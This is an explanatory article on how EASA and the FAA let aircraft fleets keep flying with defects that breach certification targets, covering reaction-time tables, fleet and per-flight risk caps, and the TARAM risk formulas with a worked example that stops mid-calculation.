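# Tolerating temporary excess risk in aircraft fleets found to violate certification targets

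## Certification targets and what follows when an aircraft type misses them

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to approve the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the EU. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets a long list of requirements. For the worst failures, this includes showing that the failure rate does not exceed a set maximum, called a certification target.

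That showing is a prediction, and once hundreds of aircraft are in service, failures, inspections and sometimes accidents reveal that it was wrong about some part or system. The authority then decides whether the defect is an unsafe condition, meaning one serious enough to require mandatory correction. If it is, the authority issues an airworthiness directive (AD), a legally binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or stop flying the aircraft type. Grounding, which forbids flight until the operator has corrected the defect, is the most drastic order an AD can contain, and authorities seldom start with it. They usually let the aircraft keep flying with the known defect and set a deadline for correcting it.

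### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known target for large passenger aircraft applies to each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors and classified by its effect on the aircraft and the people in and around it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, defines a condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. More severe conditions must be less probable, so major conditions have to be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all airplanes of the type. According to the training firm Sofema (2024), this means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour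 (10⁻⁹) or less.

The average covers the entire type. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of that design, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Some flights can therefore be much riskier than the average without breaching the target.

The figure of one in a billion is derived from the accident record. Sofema gives the historical rate as about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failure conditions caused roughly 10% of these, or one accident per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is divided equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

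10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all failure conditions together

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each one

The figure of one hundred is an assumption, not a count from any particular aircraft. A design with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test but have three times the overall target rate. EASA states the overall target directly, as a fatal accident rate "for airworthiness reasons" of no more than one in ten million flights or flying hours. Airworthiness reasons are causes in the aircraft itself.

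A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs three million flight hours annually. One catastrophic failure condition exactly at its target would occur in that fleet about once in 330 years. The overall target allows the same fleet about one fatal accident every three years.

In addition to setting probability targets, the FAA asks designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. The agency began assigning probabilities to system failures only in 1982, when designers were adding more and more functions whose loss could destroy an aircraft. It still describes the calculations as a complement to engineering judgment.

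### How an approved type comes to miss its target

EASA expects approved types to fall in a band around the overall target. Many do better than the target, because a designer who meets every minimum requirement exceeds many of them, and because aircraft do not always fly at their critical weight or speed or in critical weather. Others do worse. The design may contain an error, material or workmanship may vary undetected, failures may combine in ways the analysts did not foresee, or airlines may operate the aircraft in conditions the analysts did not consider. Some causes are simple, such as too little clearance between a pipe and the surrounding structure, corrosion, vibration, or a part that fails more often as it ages. Some affect a single production batch and others the whole type.

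Certification also rests on assumptions that only experience in service can test. *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists among them the predicted reliability of components, which engineers derive from general experience, tests or analysis. It also lists the expectations that mechanics will follow the maintenance program and that crews will have the skill to apply procedures correctly.

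How analysts classify a failure depends partly on how they expect the crew to respond. If they expect pilots to recognize the failure and deal with it, they can classify it as less than catastrophic and allow it to happen far more often than once in a billion hours. If pilots turn out not to recognize it, the aircraft misses its target by a wide margin even if the component fails at the predicted rate, because the failure belonged in a stricter class. EASA therefore examines accidents in which nothing broke, to see whether the design made the crew's mistake more likely. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the order that governs how its staff handle defects in service, requires engineers to tell certification staff what they learn about pilots' responses, so that the staff can check and correct their assumptions.

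Latent failures give no sign when they occur, so a backup system may have stopped working months before anyone needs it. The only data on how often these failures occur usually come from maintenance and crew checks, so EASA tells analysts to estimate their rates conservatively.

### Fleet risk and individual risk

The risk from a defect can be measured for the whole fleet or for one person aboard. Fleet risk is the expected harm from the defect across all affected aircraft over a stated period. Individual risk is the probability, per flight hour, that the defect kills a particular person aboard. The two measures can rank defects in opposite orders, as in the invented example below. In both fleets, each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year with 150 people aboard, and the accident kills all of them.

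| | Large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with the defect | 1,000 | 10 |
| Flight hours per year | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected accidents per year | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Fleet risk (expected deaths per year) | 45 | 4.5 |

The large fleet will produce ten times as many deaths, even though a passenger in it is ten times safer per flight hour. An authority that looked only at fleet risk could leave the small fleet alone, exposing the people flying in it to a risk that nobody would accept for passengers generally. The FAA says it calculates individual risk because the total risk for a fleet with few aircraft or few flight hours can look acceptable when the risk to a single person is not. It also tells engineers to analyze groups of aircraft separately where models or patterns of use differ significantly, since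 an average over the whole fleet can hide a higher-risk subset.

The FAA first calculates both figures assuming that nobody corrects the defect. Its "total uncorrected fleet risk" covers the remaining life of the affected aircraft. If the large fleet has 20 years left, that is six accidents and 900 deaths. For large aircraft, the agency uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), whose formulas also account for how often the defect leads to an accident and how many occupants die.

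### From a report to the review board

Most cases begin with a report from the manufacturer. In the United States, section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations requires companies that hold design or production approvals to report failures, malfunctions and defects. In Europe the manufacturer has 72 hours to report after it identifies a possible unsafe condition, but this deadline doesn't limit how long it takes to recognize the condition in the first place. If the hazard is immediate and particularly significant, EASA expects a telephone call or something equally fast. Within 30 days the manufacturer should follow up with its view on whether an unsafe condition exists, its first findings, and a risk assessment to support continued flight or the measures needed in the meantime.

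The FAA feeds these reports into a process called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data, along with reports from airlines and repair stations, accident databases and the findings of its own inspectors. A senior engineer, or preferably a group from several disciplines, sorts the incoming events. An urgent hazard goes straight to emergency action. An event of negligible risk goes on file, where it may later turn out to be part of a trend. If an AD already deals with the hazard, staff link the new report to it. Everything else that might be a hazard goes to an aviation safety engineer for investigation and a quantitative risk analysis.

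That engineer calculates the fleet risk and the individual risk and compares them with the FAA's guidelines for each class of aircraft. If the risks exceed the guidelines, the engineer also calculates how long the fleet can fly before the accumulated risk reaches another limit that applies during the correction. A specialist who took no part in the analysis must review it.

The case then goes to a Corrective Action Review Board if the calculated risk is above two-thirds of the guideline. Every recommendation for an AD also goes to the board, whatever the calculated risk. The two-thirds trigger leaves some room for error in the calculation. The FAA advises engineers to test how sensitive their result is to its inputs when the uncertainty is high and the risk is in that region.

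The manager of the responsible certification branch and a technical advisor chair the board together. Its members include at least three engineers besides the one presenting the case, one with experience of the hazard and two from other disciplines. People from flight test, aircraft evaluation and production oversight also sit on the board. One stated aim is to reduce the number of safety decisions that depend on one person's judgment. The board may accept the engineer's recommendation, choose another course, or postpone the decision until it has more information. It tries to reach consensus, and the manager decides if it cannot.

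A board can also conclude that the risk exceeds the guideline but that the FAA should take no action, in which case the branch manager must sign a memo accepting the risk. The memo is a modest safeguard that records who accepted the risk.

If the board chooses an AD, the assigned engineer starts the rulemaking and later monitors service data to check whether the correction has reduced the risk. The corrective action can be an inspection, a replacement part, new software, a limit on how crews may operate the aircraft or, at the most extreme, grounding.

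### Ordinary, immediate and emergency directives

The FAA has three ways to issue an AD, which differ mainly in when the public can comment. Ordinarily, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and then adopts a final rule with a compliance period. The aircraft keep flying throughout, so the FAA includes the time for drafting and comment when it calculates the fleet's total risk before correction.

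The agency issues an immediately adopted rule as a "final rule; request for comment", so operators must comply first and can object afterwards. An emergency AD is for hazards too urgent to wait even for publication. The FAA sends it directly to owners and operators, and it takes effect when they receive it. If possible, the engineer analyzes an urgent hazard first, but may leave the full risk calculation and the search for causes until the emergency rule is under way.

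An emergency AD may ground a fleet, or it may require only an inspection or a change to the crew's instructions.

### Aircraft designed abroad

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the aviation authority of the country where an aircraft type was designed is responsible for that type's continuing safety worldwide. The FAA therefore leads on Boeing aircraft and EASA on Airbus. The lead authority publishes its findings and required actions, and other authorities normally turn them into binding orders for their own operators.

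The FAA and foreign authorities do not have to agree. The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* describes a TARAM analysis as a way to reach a resolution with them. The FAA may order something different for a foreign aircraft, or decide on technical grounds that no airworthiness directive (AD) is necessary, but its engineers must first take either question to the review board. If the danger is immediate, the FAA notifies the foreign authority and acts without waiting for it.

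### Missing a target and being unsafe to fly

In Europe, EASA bases a finding of an unsafe condition on evidence from service, analysis or tests. An unsafe condition exists if an event may occur that would kill people, greatly reduce safety margins or leave the crew unable to work reliably, unless someone shows that the event's probability is within the certification limit. An unsafe condition also exists if there is an unacceptable risk to people outside the aircraft, or if equipment meant to help occupants survive a crash fails. EASA must issue an AD once it determines that an unsafe condition exists in one aircraft and is likely to exist or develop in others.

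When a system is defective, EASA assumes an unsafe condition unless someone can show that the aircraft still meets the safety objectives for hazardous and catastrophic failures. In Europe, a catastrophic failure condition is therefore presumed unsafe if its probability exceeds one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption if the violation has no dangerous consequence. Conversely, a design that complies with every requirement can be unsafe if the requirements did not cover what happened.

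American practice separates the two more sharply. The legal test is similar. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) quotes it as an unsafe condition "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". But FAA engineers apply the test by comparing predicted harm with the risk guidelines, and under the draft FAA handbook they are not to use TARAM to validate or invalidate an earlier certification. A defect that exceeds its certification target tenfold can fall below those guidelines if it affects only a few old aircraft. The National Academies committee was particularly interested in how far certification analysis and in-service analysis had diverged, and it argued that certification data could improve in-service analysis. That seems right, at least where the original fault analysis already shows how the failure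 could spread.

According to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the calculated risk is one factor among several and does not by itself determine whether a condition is unsafe. The National Academies report that, under the manual of the FAA's Seattle office, the review board is also meant to consider lessons from past accidents, danger to maintenance workers, the fail-safe principle, and the visibility of the event. For some hazards, such as ignition sources in fuel tanks, the FAA has decided as a matter of policy to write ADs, and its engineers may skip the risk calculation.

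Aircraft may be allowed to keep flying even after a firm finding that a condition is unsafe. Every European AD has to state a compliance time, and operators may generally fly with the defect until it expires. The reasoning is that a defect adds much less risk over a short period than over a long one. The large fleet in the example above would have an expected six accidents if nobody corrected the defect in 20 years, and 0.075 if operators corrected every aircraft at the end of three months. Few people would call six accidents tolerable. An expected 0.075 accidents means about a one-in-thirteen chance of killing 150 people, and whether that is acceptable depends on how grounding 1,000 aircraft would affect the public, which EASA considers itself bound to weigh. Its guidance converts that judgment into reaction times, the average periods for which affected aircraft may fly before correction.

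## The European allowance for excess risk during repairs

EASA sets out its method for choosing reaction times in GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), a few pages of guidance material (GM) on the rule of the same number, which requires every AD to state a compliance time. The rule sets no maximum. The guidance adds a formula, a table calculated from it, and two further limits. The guidance is not binding, and EASA wants engineers to use it alongside their own judgment. The numbers are for large passenger aircraft, though EASA thinks the main principles could also apply to helicopters and small private aircraft.

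The current text carries a decision number from 2012, but the method is older. An earlier edition of EASA's guidance lists a section with the same title. The reasoning is probably older than EASA, which the EU created in 2002. The text describes probability-based safety assessment as a recent development, and the FAA was already assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982. The UK Civil Aviation Authority uses the same text and numbers, replacing EASA's name with its own. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-04 (D)* (2024), a package of changes to the surrounding guidance, does not change the section.

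### A quarter of the lifetime risk

The method starts from the overall target of no more than one fatal accident for airworthiness reasons per ten million flight hours. EASA applies this target to the average over an aircraft's whole life, so a short period of higher risk can be acceptable. An aircraft that spent 10% of its life at ten times the normal risk would have roughly double the average risk, which EASA says may not be in the public interest. It considers an increase of one third over the design's basic risk "probably" acceptable. To keep the total within the target, the design's basic risk can then be at most three quarters of the target, which leaves one quarter for unforeseen defects.

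EASA divides that quarter by ten, on the grounds that an investigation found that about ten such defects might arise during the life of one aircraft. It gives no details of the investigation. Each defect leads to a campaign, the organized effort to correct it on every affected aircraft. For an aircraft with a design life of 60,000 hours, the allowance works out as follows:

Lifetime risk at the target: 10⁻⁷ × 60,000 = 0.006

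Share for unforeseen defects: 0.006 × ¼ = 0.0015

Share for each campaign: 0.0015 ÷ 10 = 0.00015

Each campaign may therefore add a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe to each affected aircraft.

EASA admits that the size and length of the excess had been "a matter of some arbitrary judgement" and says it wants to rationalize that judgment. The formula makes decisions consistent across defects, but the one-third increase is still a choice. If EASA had chosen one fifth, each campaign would be allowed an excess risk of 1 in 10,000, and every deadline would be a third shorter.

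The allowance also depends on how long the aircraft is expected to last. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, an undated set of slides on the method, assumes a life of 30,000 hours, which gives an allowance of 0.000075. This is half of EASA's figure and would leave half the time to correct the same defect. The difference arises because the method averages risk over the aircraft's life, but a passenger has no reason to care how many more years the aircraft will fly.

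### From the allowance to a deadline

To find the reaction time, an engineer divides the allowance by the risk that the defect adds:

average reaction time in hours = 0.00015 ÷ added probability of catastrophe per flight hour

At 1 in 10 million per hour this gives 1,500 hours, and at 1 in a million it gives 150. EASA's table applies the same division and converts the hours into calendar time, assuming an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. The last column below adds the hours as a share of a 60,000-hour aircraft life.

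| Added risk of catastrophe per flight hour | Average reaction time (flight hours) | Calendar time | Share of the aircraft's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 15 months | 6.25% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 12 months | 5% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 6 months | 2.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 3 months | 1.25% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 6 weeks | 0.5% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3 weeks | 0.25% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 | Return to base | 0.025% |

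An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year takes 5.2 weeks to fly 300 hours, so an operator who used the full six weeks would exceed the allowance by about 15%.

For a fleet, the reaction time is the average time until an aircraft is corrected. If operators correct the aircraft at a steady pace, the last one flies with the defect for twice the average. For a defect that carries a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, that aircraft flies uncorrected for a year and accumulates twice the allowed excess risk. The compliance time in an AD, which applies to every aircraft, can therefore be about double the time in the table.

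The calculation covers only aircraft that may have the defect. An engineer may not lower the average risk by including aircraft known to be free of it, but may spread the risk over the whole fleet if nobody knows which aircraft are affected. Suppose that 50 aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 contain parts from a bad batch, and that these parts add a risk of 1 in a million per hour. If the manufacturer's records identify the 50, the table allows them an average of 150 hours. If the records are lost, the average risk across the fleet is 1 in 20 million per hour, and the table allows 3,000 hours. Tracing the parts therefore shortens the manufacturer's deadline from 3,000 hours to 150, although the other 950 aircraft then need no inspection.

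Dividing an allowance by a single rate also assumes that the rate stays constant, but parts that wear out become more likely to fail as they age. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* proposes replacing the constant rate with a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model that can represent this increase. The example is a piece of engine equipment whose failure could stop both engines during takeoff. With the given shape parameter of 2.9 and scale of 470 hours, a new part has about a 1% chance of failing in its first 100 hours, while a part that has survived 400 hours has about a 43% chance of failing in the next 100. A constant rate with the same average life would give 21% for both. The slides present the change as a way to time corrections more precisely and disrupt operators less. It would also show that some older parts need replacing much sooner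 than the constant rate suggests.

### Temporary measures and uncertain estimates

EASA expects engineers, before they use the table, to establish every measure that could reduce the risk in the meantime, such as inspections, crew drills, or route restrictions. They then identify which aircraft are still at risk and estimate the remaining rate with "reasonably cautious assumptions". The deadline depends on that remaining risk, so its reliability depends on how accurately engineers estimate the effect of the temporary measures.

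Suppose a fleet of 400 aircraft has a faulty valve that adds a risk of 3 in a million per hour, which is too high for ordinary flights under the limit described below. Mechanics check the valve before every flight and are expected to find nine out of ten valves that are about to fail. This would reduce the risk to 3 in 10 million, so the fleet is allowed an average of 500 hours per aircraft, or two months. If the mechanics actually find only half of the failing valves, the remaining risk is 1.5 in a million and the fleet should have had 100 hours per aircraft. After 500 hours, each aircraft has used five times its allowance on average. The same problem occurs when the fleet relies on a crew drill that pilots do not perform as expected.

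If engineers underestimate the rate by a factor of ten, a single campaign can use up the allowance for all ten campaigns.

Manufacturers may also have little time to refine the estimate. EASA encourages them to finish their analysis within three months of reporting a defect and accepts that complex cases take longer. But a defect at 5 in 10 million per hour has an average reaction time of six weeks, so an urgent deadline has to be based on the early risk assessment due within 30 days.

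Under EASA's internal procedure, *Continuing airworthiness of type design (CAP)* (2024), the manufacturer investigates the defect, proposes the correction and supplies the risk assessment. EASA's project certification manager, the official responsible for the type, then reviews the case and agrees on the action. In controversial cases the manager can consult senior experts or one of EASA's internal safety boards.

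### Limits on a single flight and on the whole fleet

Under the formula alone, almost any risk would be acceptable if the exposure were short enough. An aircraft could fly for an hour and a half with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per hour. EASA considers that unacceptable for the people on those few flights, however little it changes the aircraft's lifetime average, so it caps the risk on any ordinary flight at 2 in a million per hour, 20 times the overall target. A defect exactly at the cap can remain for an average of 75 flight hours, or about nine days of normal use.

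Above the cap, EASA sees grounding as the only option, except for specially authorized flights to bring empty aircraft home. The bottom row of the table applies only to those flights.

The cap is high compared with the fatal accident rate from all causes, including operational ones, which EASA puts at about 1 in a million per hour. A defect at the cap adds twice that risk, so the people aboard face three times the usual danger. The cap is also 2,000 times the certification target for a single catastrophic failure condition. The table allows an average of six months to correct a condition that misses its target by a factor of 100.

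The other limit concerns the fleet. With 100 affected aircraft, a campaign that uses its full allowance has a 0.015 probability of a catastrophe. That probability grows with the number of aircraft, and EASA says it must not exceed 0.1 for the whole fleet during the correction period. The size at which this limit takes over from the table is:

0.1 ÷ 0.00015 ≈ 670 aircraft

For fleets above that size, the average reaction time is 0.1 divided by the product of the number of aircraft and the added risk per hour. This formula treats the expected number of accidents as the probability of an accident, which is accurate enough when the number is small.

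The two invented fleets from the previous section show what each limit does. The large fleet has 1,000 aircraft and a defect at 1 in 10 million per hour. The table would allow 1,500 hours, but this would mean 0.15 expected accidents, so the fleet limit cuts the average to 1,000 hours, or four months. Correcting every aircraft at the end of three months would be acceptable, with 0.075 expected accidents. The small fleet has ten aircraft and a defect at 1 in a million per hour. It gets three weeks, even though that means only 0.0015 expected accidents, because the allowance for each aircraft does not grow when the fleet is small.

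In the example of the bad batch with lost records, the fleet limit reduces 3,000 hours to 2,000. The limit therefore corrects some of the leniency that comes from spreading the risk, but only in a large fleet.

The fleet limit is based on accidents rather than deaths, so it is the same for 50-seat aircraft as for 400-seat aircraft. It also applies separately to each campaign. If a large fleet went through ten campaigns and each reached the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe from those known defects would be about 65%. For a fleet of 670 aircraft, those ten campaigns would account for one expected accident over 20 years, compared with three from the design's own share of the target.

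### Hazardous failures

EASA treats hazardous failure conditions in a similar way. These are less severe than catastrophic ones but can, for example, greatly reduce safety margins or leave the crew too overloaded to work reliably. Certification allows each a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour, 100 times the figure for a catastrophic condition. The upper boundary for their reaction times is also 100 times higher, at 2 in 10,000 per hour. The probability of a hazardous event across the fleet during the correction must stay at or below 0.5.

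That fleet limit is only five times looser, so it can set the deadline in much smaller fleets. If the allowance for each aircraft also rises by a factor of 100, to 0.015, the fleet limit sets the deadline for fleets of about 33 aircraft or more.

The fleet limit produces odd results for large fleets. If 1,000 aircraft have a hazardous condition at 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is 100 times its certification target, the limit allows them an average of 50 hours, less than a week. A catastrophic condition in the same fleet, also at 100 times its target, is allowed 1,000 hours. The hazardous event is much more frequent, which explains part of the difference, but it is hard to see why the less severe condition should have a deadline 20 times shorter when the two rates are equally tolerable under certification standards.

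### Why EASA accepts any excess risk

Only grounding the aircraft would eliminate the excess risk immediately. EASA says it has a duty to provide the public with aviation services and should therefore consider the harm of restricting or removing them. It gives no method for measuring that harm, and the table allows the same time whether passengers have plenty of other flights or none.

Authorities used to compare the cost of a proposed action with the "risk cost", the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe costs €1 billion and the large fleet flies with its defect for three months, the expected 0.075 accidents have a risk cost of €75 million, or €75,000 per aircraft. Grounding an airliner for three months would almost certainly cost more. But if the permanent repair is expensive enough, the same comparison can be repeated every three months for 20 years to justify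 leaving the defect unrepaired.

EASA still considers the comparison useful, but only within the safety target. An option is unacceptable if it leads to a significant long-term violation, no matter how much it saves. Cost can therefore help decide how quickly operators correct a defect, but not whether they may leave the type above its target indefinitely. This division is sensible, although EASA doesn't define "significant" or "long-term".

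The formula cannot maintain that division for small violations. A defect that adds 2.5 in a billion per hour exceeds the certification target for a single condition, but its reaction time would be 60,000 hours, the aircraft's entire life. In such cases, the duty to correct the defect has to come from the rule on unsafe conditions. EASA's procedure requires its staff to restore an acceptable level of safety while keeping their decisions proportionate and consistent. They must also make every effort to find a final correction that ends repeated inspections or restrictions.

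EASA also argues that the allowance is small compared with the total risk of flying. Averaged over an aircraft's life, the ten campaigns together add 2.5 in 100 million per hour, or 2.5% of the assumed fatal accident rate from all causes. This is reassuring about the allowance's size but does little to justify it, since almost any single cause of accidents looks small beside the total. The argument also gets weaker as flying gets safer. If the rate from all causes fell to 1 in 5 million, a defect at the cap would add ten times as much risk as all other causes combined.

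### When the lifetime account does not balance

The figure of ten campaigns is an estimate, and the guidance includes no step for checking how many an aircraft has already been through. The eleventh campaign therefore gets the same allowance as the first. If the design uses exactly three quarters of the target, 20 full campaigns bring the lifetime average to 125% of the target, and 30 bring it to 150%. A campaign that finishes early uses less than its allowance, so an aircraft can go through more than ten and still meet the target. Someone would have to keep a running total for each aircraft type to know whether the target is met.

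Repair campaigns can also overlap. EASA says that no flight should carry more than 20 times the target risk, but its procedure has engineers assess one defect at a time. Two defects that each add a risk of 1.5 in a million per hour would both pass, even though their combined risk exceeds the cap.

The three-quarters share for the design is doubtful too. The usual derivation of the certification target divides the full 1 in 10 million among 100 failure conditions and reserves nothing for defects found later. A design exactly at every limit would have used the whole target before its first campaign, and ten full campaigns would raise its average to 125% of the target. EASA's best answer is that designers exceed the minimum requirements in many areas, so real designs often have some margin. That is plausible for a good design, but harder to trust for an aircraft type in which a serious error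 has just been found.

A larger omission is the risk before discovery, since the allowance covers only the correction period and the defect may have been present since the aircraft was built. A defect with a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour that goes unnoticed for five years has already exposed each aircraft to a 0.0015 chance of catastrophe, which is the entire lifetime share for unforeseen defects. The reaction table would then allow another six months on average. A repair deadline cannot reduce past exposure, and counting that exposure would mean grounding almost every aircraft with an old defect. But because the method leaves it out, it limits only the risk added by slow repairs and does not guarantee that an aircraft will meet its lifetime target.

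### Passengers who do not know about the defect

No passenger takes the average risk over an aircraft's life. Someone who flies during a campaign gets no benefit from the safer flights that other people took ten years earlier. Frequent travelers come closest to the average because they take many flights on different aircraft, and most of those flights fall outside any campaign. A person who flies once may do so while the risk is elevated. Pilots and cabin crew may spend hundreds of hours on the affected aircraft before operators have corrected them all.

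Passengers usually do not know about the excess risk. EASA sends airworthiness directives to manufacturers and national aviation authorities, and its guidance on reaction times has no provision for telling the people on board. The guidance mentions passengers only as people who know the total risk of flying. They may know it, but accepting the usual total does not mean agreeing to three times as much on a particular aircraft.

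How much this matters depends on the defect. A defect that adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour adds 2 in 10 million to a two-hour flight, a tenth of the risk from all other causes. Few people would change their plans over that, and passengers already fly in aircraft whose safety varies by more than this without being told. At the cap, the additional risk on the same flight is 1 in 250,000, twice the risk from all other causes. Passengers could reasonably want to know about that and choose another flight. The cap limits the risk they can be exposed to without their knowledge, but it does not replace their consent.

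### A maximum, not a schedule

EASA describes the result of the calculation as the theoretical maximum reaction time and a starting point for judgment. Many of the inputs are judgments too, and factors that cannot be quantified may change the final decision. EASA also warns against using the method to avoid a quicker correction when one is possible "without high expense or disruption of services". For example, if a defect has an average reaction time of 12 months but spares are available and mechanics could replace the part during an overnight stop, the airline should not have a year to replace it.

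This warning is easy to overlook. The table gives a number of hours, but "high expense" is not quantified, and the manufacturer that proposes the schedule has its own reasons to prefer a later date. Once the AD is in force, an operator that corrects its aircraft on the last permitted day has complied. Anyone who wants a faster repair therefore has to press for it before EASA sets the compliance time.

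## How the FAA calculates the risk of a defect

To use EASA's reaction table, an engineer needs to know how much risk a defect adds per flight hour. Calculating this is usually harder than looking up the deadline, and the FAA has a written method for it, called TARAM. Before the first TARAM handbook appeared in 2011, the agency had formal guidance of this kind only for engines and auxiliary power units. For the rest of a large aircraft, its staff relied on engineering judgment and borrowed very loosely from the certification guidance, according to the FAA's draft policy statement. Engines, small aircraft and helicopters still have their own methods.

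TARAM estimates how often a defect will occur, how likely it is to cause an accident, and how many of the people aboard would die, then multiplies the three. The formulas below come from the FAA's 2025 draft revision of the handbook, but their basic structure is the same as in 2011.

### The chain from a defect to an accident

The engineer first defines the condition under study, which is the failure, defect or error where the analysis starts. The engineer then traces how that condition could lead to an unsafe outcome, such as an uncontrolled crash or a runway overrun. The FAA wants the outcome to be a specific event rather than a category such as "catastrophic", because the calculation requires a historical death rate for that kind of event.

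The engineer multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the chain, each given that the previous step has happened, to get the conditional probability that the defect, once it occurs, leads to the accident. The engineer can stop at the first event with a known fatal injury ratio, the share of people exposed to such events who have died. For example, if a landing-gear strut fails, the gear may collapse, and the aircraft may then leave the runway and catch fire. The ratio for gear collapses already includes deaths from the fires that followed them, so the engineer needs only the probability that a failed strut makes the gear collapse.

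Some defects make an accident worse without causing it. A jammed emergency exit, for example, may trap people after a crash. In that case, the engineer counts only the deaths that a working exit would have prevented.

The handbook's main worked example involves a fictional airliner with 74 seats. A control unit for the passenger entertainment system, mounted above the cabin ceiling, gave off smoke and sparks after a capacitor short-circuited. The engineer finds eight other short-circuits of the same kind. In one of the nine cases, the failure burned through the metal box meant to contain a fire. The chain of events therefore runs from a short-circuit to a burn-through, an uncontrolled fire, and a crash.

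### The inputs

TARAM has seven inputs for a defect whose failure rate does not change with age.

| Input | Meaning | Value for the entertainment unit |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (F) | How often the condition occurs per flight hour | 9 in 8.64 million |
| Utilization (U) | Average flight hours per aircraft per day | 2.1 |
| Number of aircraft (Σ) | Average size of the affected fleet during the period | 335 |
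| Time (T) | Length of the period in days | 12,053 |
| Conditional probability (CP) | Chance that the condition leads to the accident | 0.005 |
| Fatal injury ratio (FIR) | Share of the people exposed who die in such an accident | 0.68 |
| Exposed occupants (EO) | Seats plus crew | 78 |

The period of 12,053 days is 33 years, because the manufacturer plans to build the type for three more years and the last aircraft should then fly for 30. If the retirement age is unknown, the FAA normally assumes 35 years. The fleet has 562 aircraft at the time of the analysis, but it will shrink as they retire, so the engineer uses the average of 335. Using 562 for the whole 33 years would overstate the flying by about two-thirds. The count normally covers the worldwide fleet, including aircraft not yet built unless the manufacturer will correct the defect in production.

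The FAA calculates the fatal injury ratio from all past events of the same type, whether or not anyone died. It divides the number of deaths, including those on the ground, by the number of people who were aboard. The ratio can exceed one because people on the ground are counted only if they died, and the National Academies noted that the FAA had occasionally used ratios above one. The FAA counts seats instead of actual passengers because occupancy changes over time and data on it can be hard to obtain.

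### The formulas

Fleet risk in fatalities = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

Fleet risk in weighted events = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR

Individual risk per flight hour = F × CP × FIR

The total flight hours are the product of utilization, number of aircraft and time. Multiplying these hours by the frequency gives the expected number of times the condition will occur, and multiplying that number by the conditional probability gives the expected number of accidents.

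The two fleet formulas are the same except that one includes the number of people aboard. The weighted-event formula leaves it out, so a crash with a fatal injury ratio of 0.68 counts as 0.68 weighted events whether the aircraft carries 78 people or 400. The draft uses weighted events for aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants and fatalities for larger ones, so a defect in a small airliner does not look minor just because each crash would kill fewer people.

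The engineer normally uses average values to calculate individual risk, but some flights may be riskier than average, for example because a backup system has already failed. If at least ten such flights are statistically expected, the engineer calculates the individual risk for those flights. The minimum of ten excludes combinations of bad luck that will probably never happen.

If the FAA decides that an AD is necessary, the engineer repeats the fleet calculation for shorter periods. The agency uses the fleet risk over the next 90 days to help rank its cases, on a scale where a tenfold increase in risk adds two points. The fleet risk for the control program covers a period that begins with the review board's decision and includes the time needed to design the repair, write the AD and supply parts. The period also includes the average time operators take to install the repair, which the engineer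 can estimate as half the compliance time.

The engineer solves the same formula for time to find how many days the fleet can fly before it reaches the control program's limit. The draft calls this the "management time for control program," and staff use it for planning.

The rules for special cases are less convincing. Suppose a condition that occurs once in a million hours leads 10% of the time to a crash that kills everyone on board and 25% of the time to a different accident that kills 40% of them. Each accident gives a passenger an individual risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, so the total is 2 in 10 million. But engineers following the handbook would average the individual risks, weighted by the probability of each accident, and get only 1 in 10 million. They would correctly add the fleet risks.

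Another problem arises when an accident endangers only a few people aboard. If it always kills one passenger and threatens nobody else, the handbook sets the fatal injury ratio for fleet risk at 1.0 and the number of exposed occupants at one. The engineer would use weighted events because fewer than 150 occupants are exposed. Taken literally, the rules count that one death as a full weighted event, the same as a crash that kills all 149 people aboard.

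### The entertainment unit, with two different fire probabilities

The handbook estimates that an uncontrolled fire would follow 1 in 20 burn-throughs and that 9 in 10 such fires would cause a crash. The calculation is then:

Future flight hours: 2.1 × 335 × 12,053 ≈ 8.48 million

Expected short-circuits: 8.48 million × 9 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 8.8

Conditional probability: 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005

Expected crashes: 8.8 × 0.005 ≈ 0.044

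Fleet risk: 0.044 × 0.68 ≈ 0.03 weighted events

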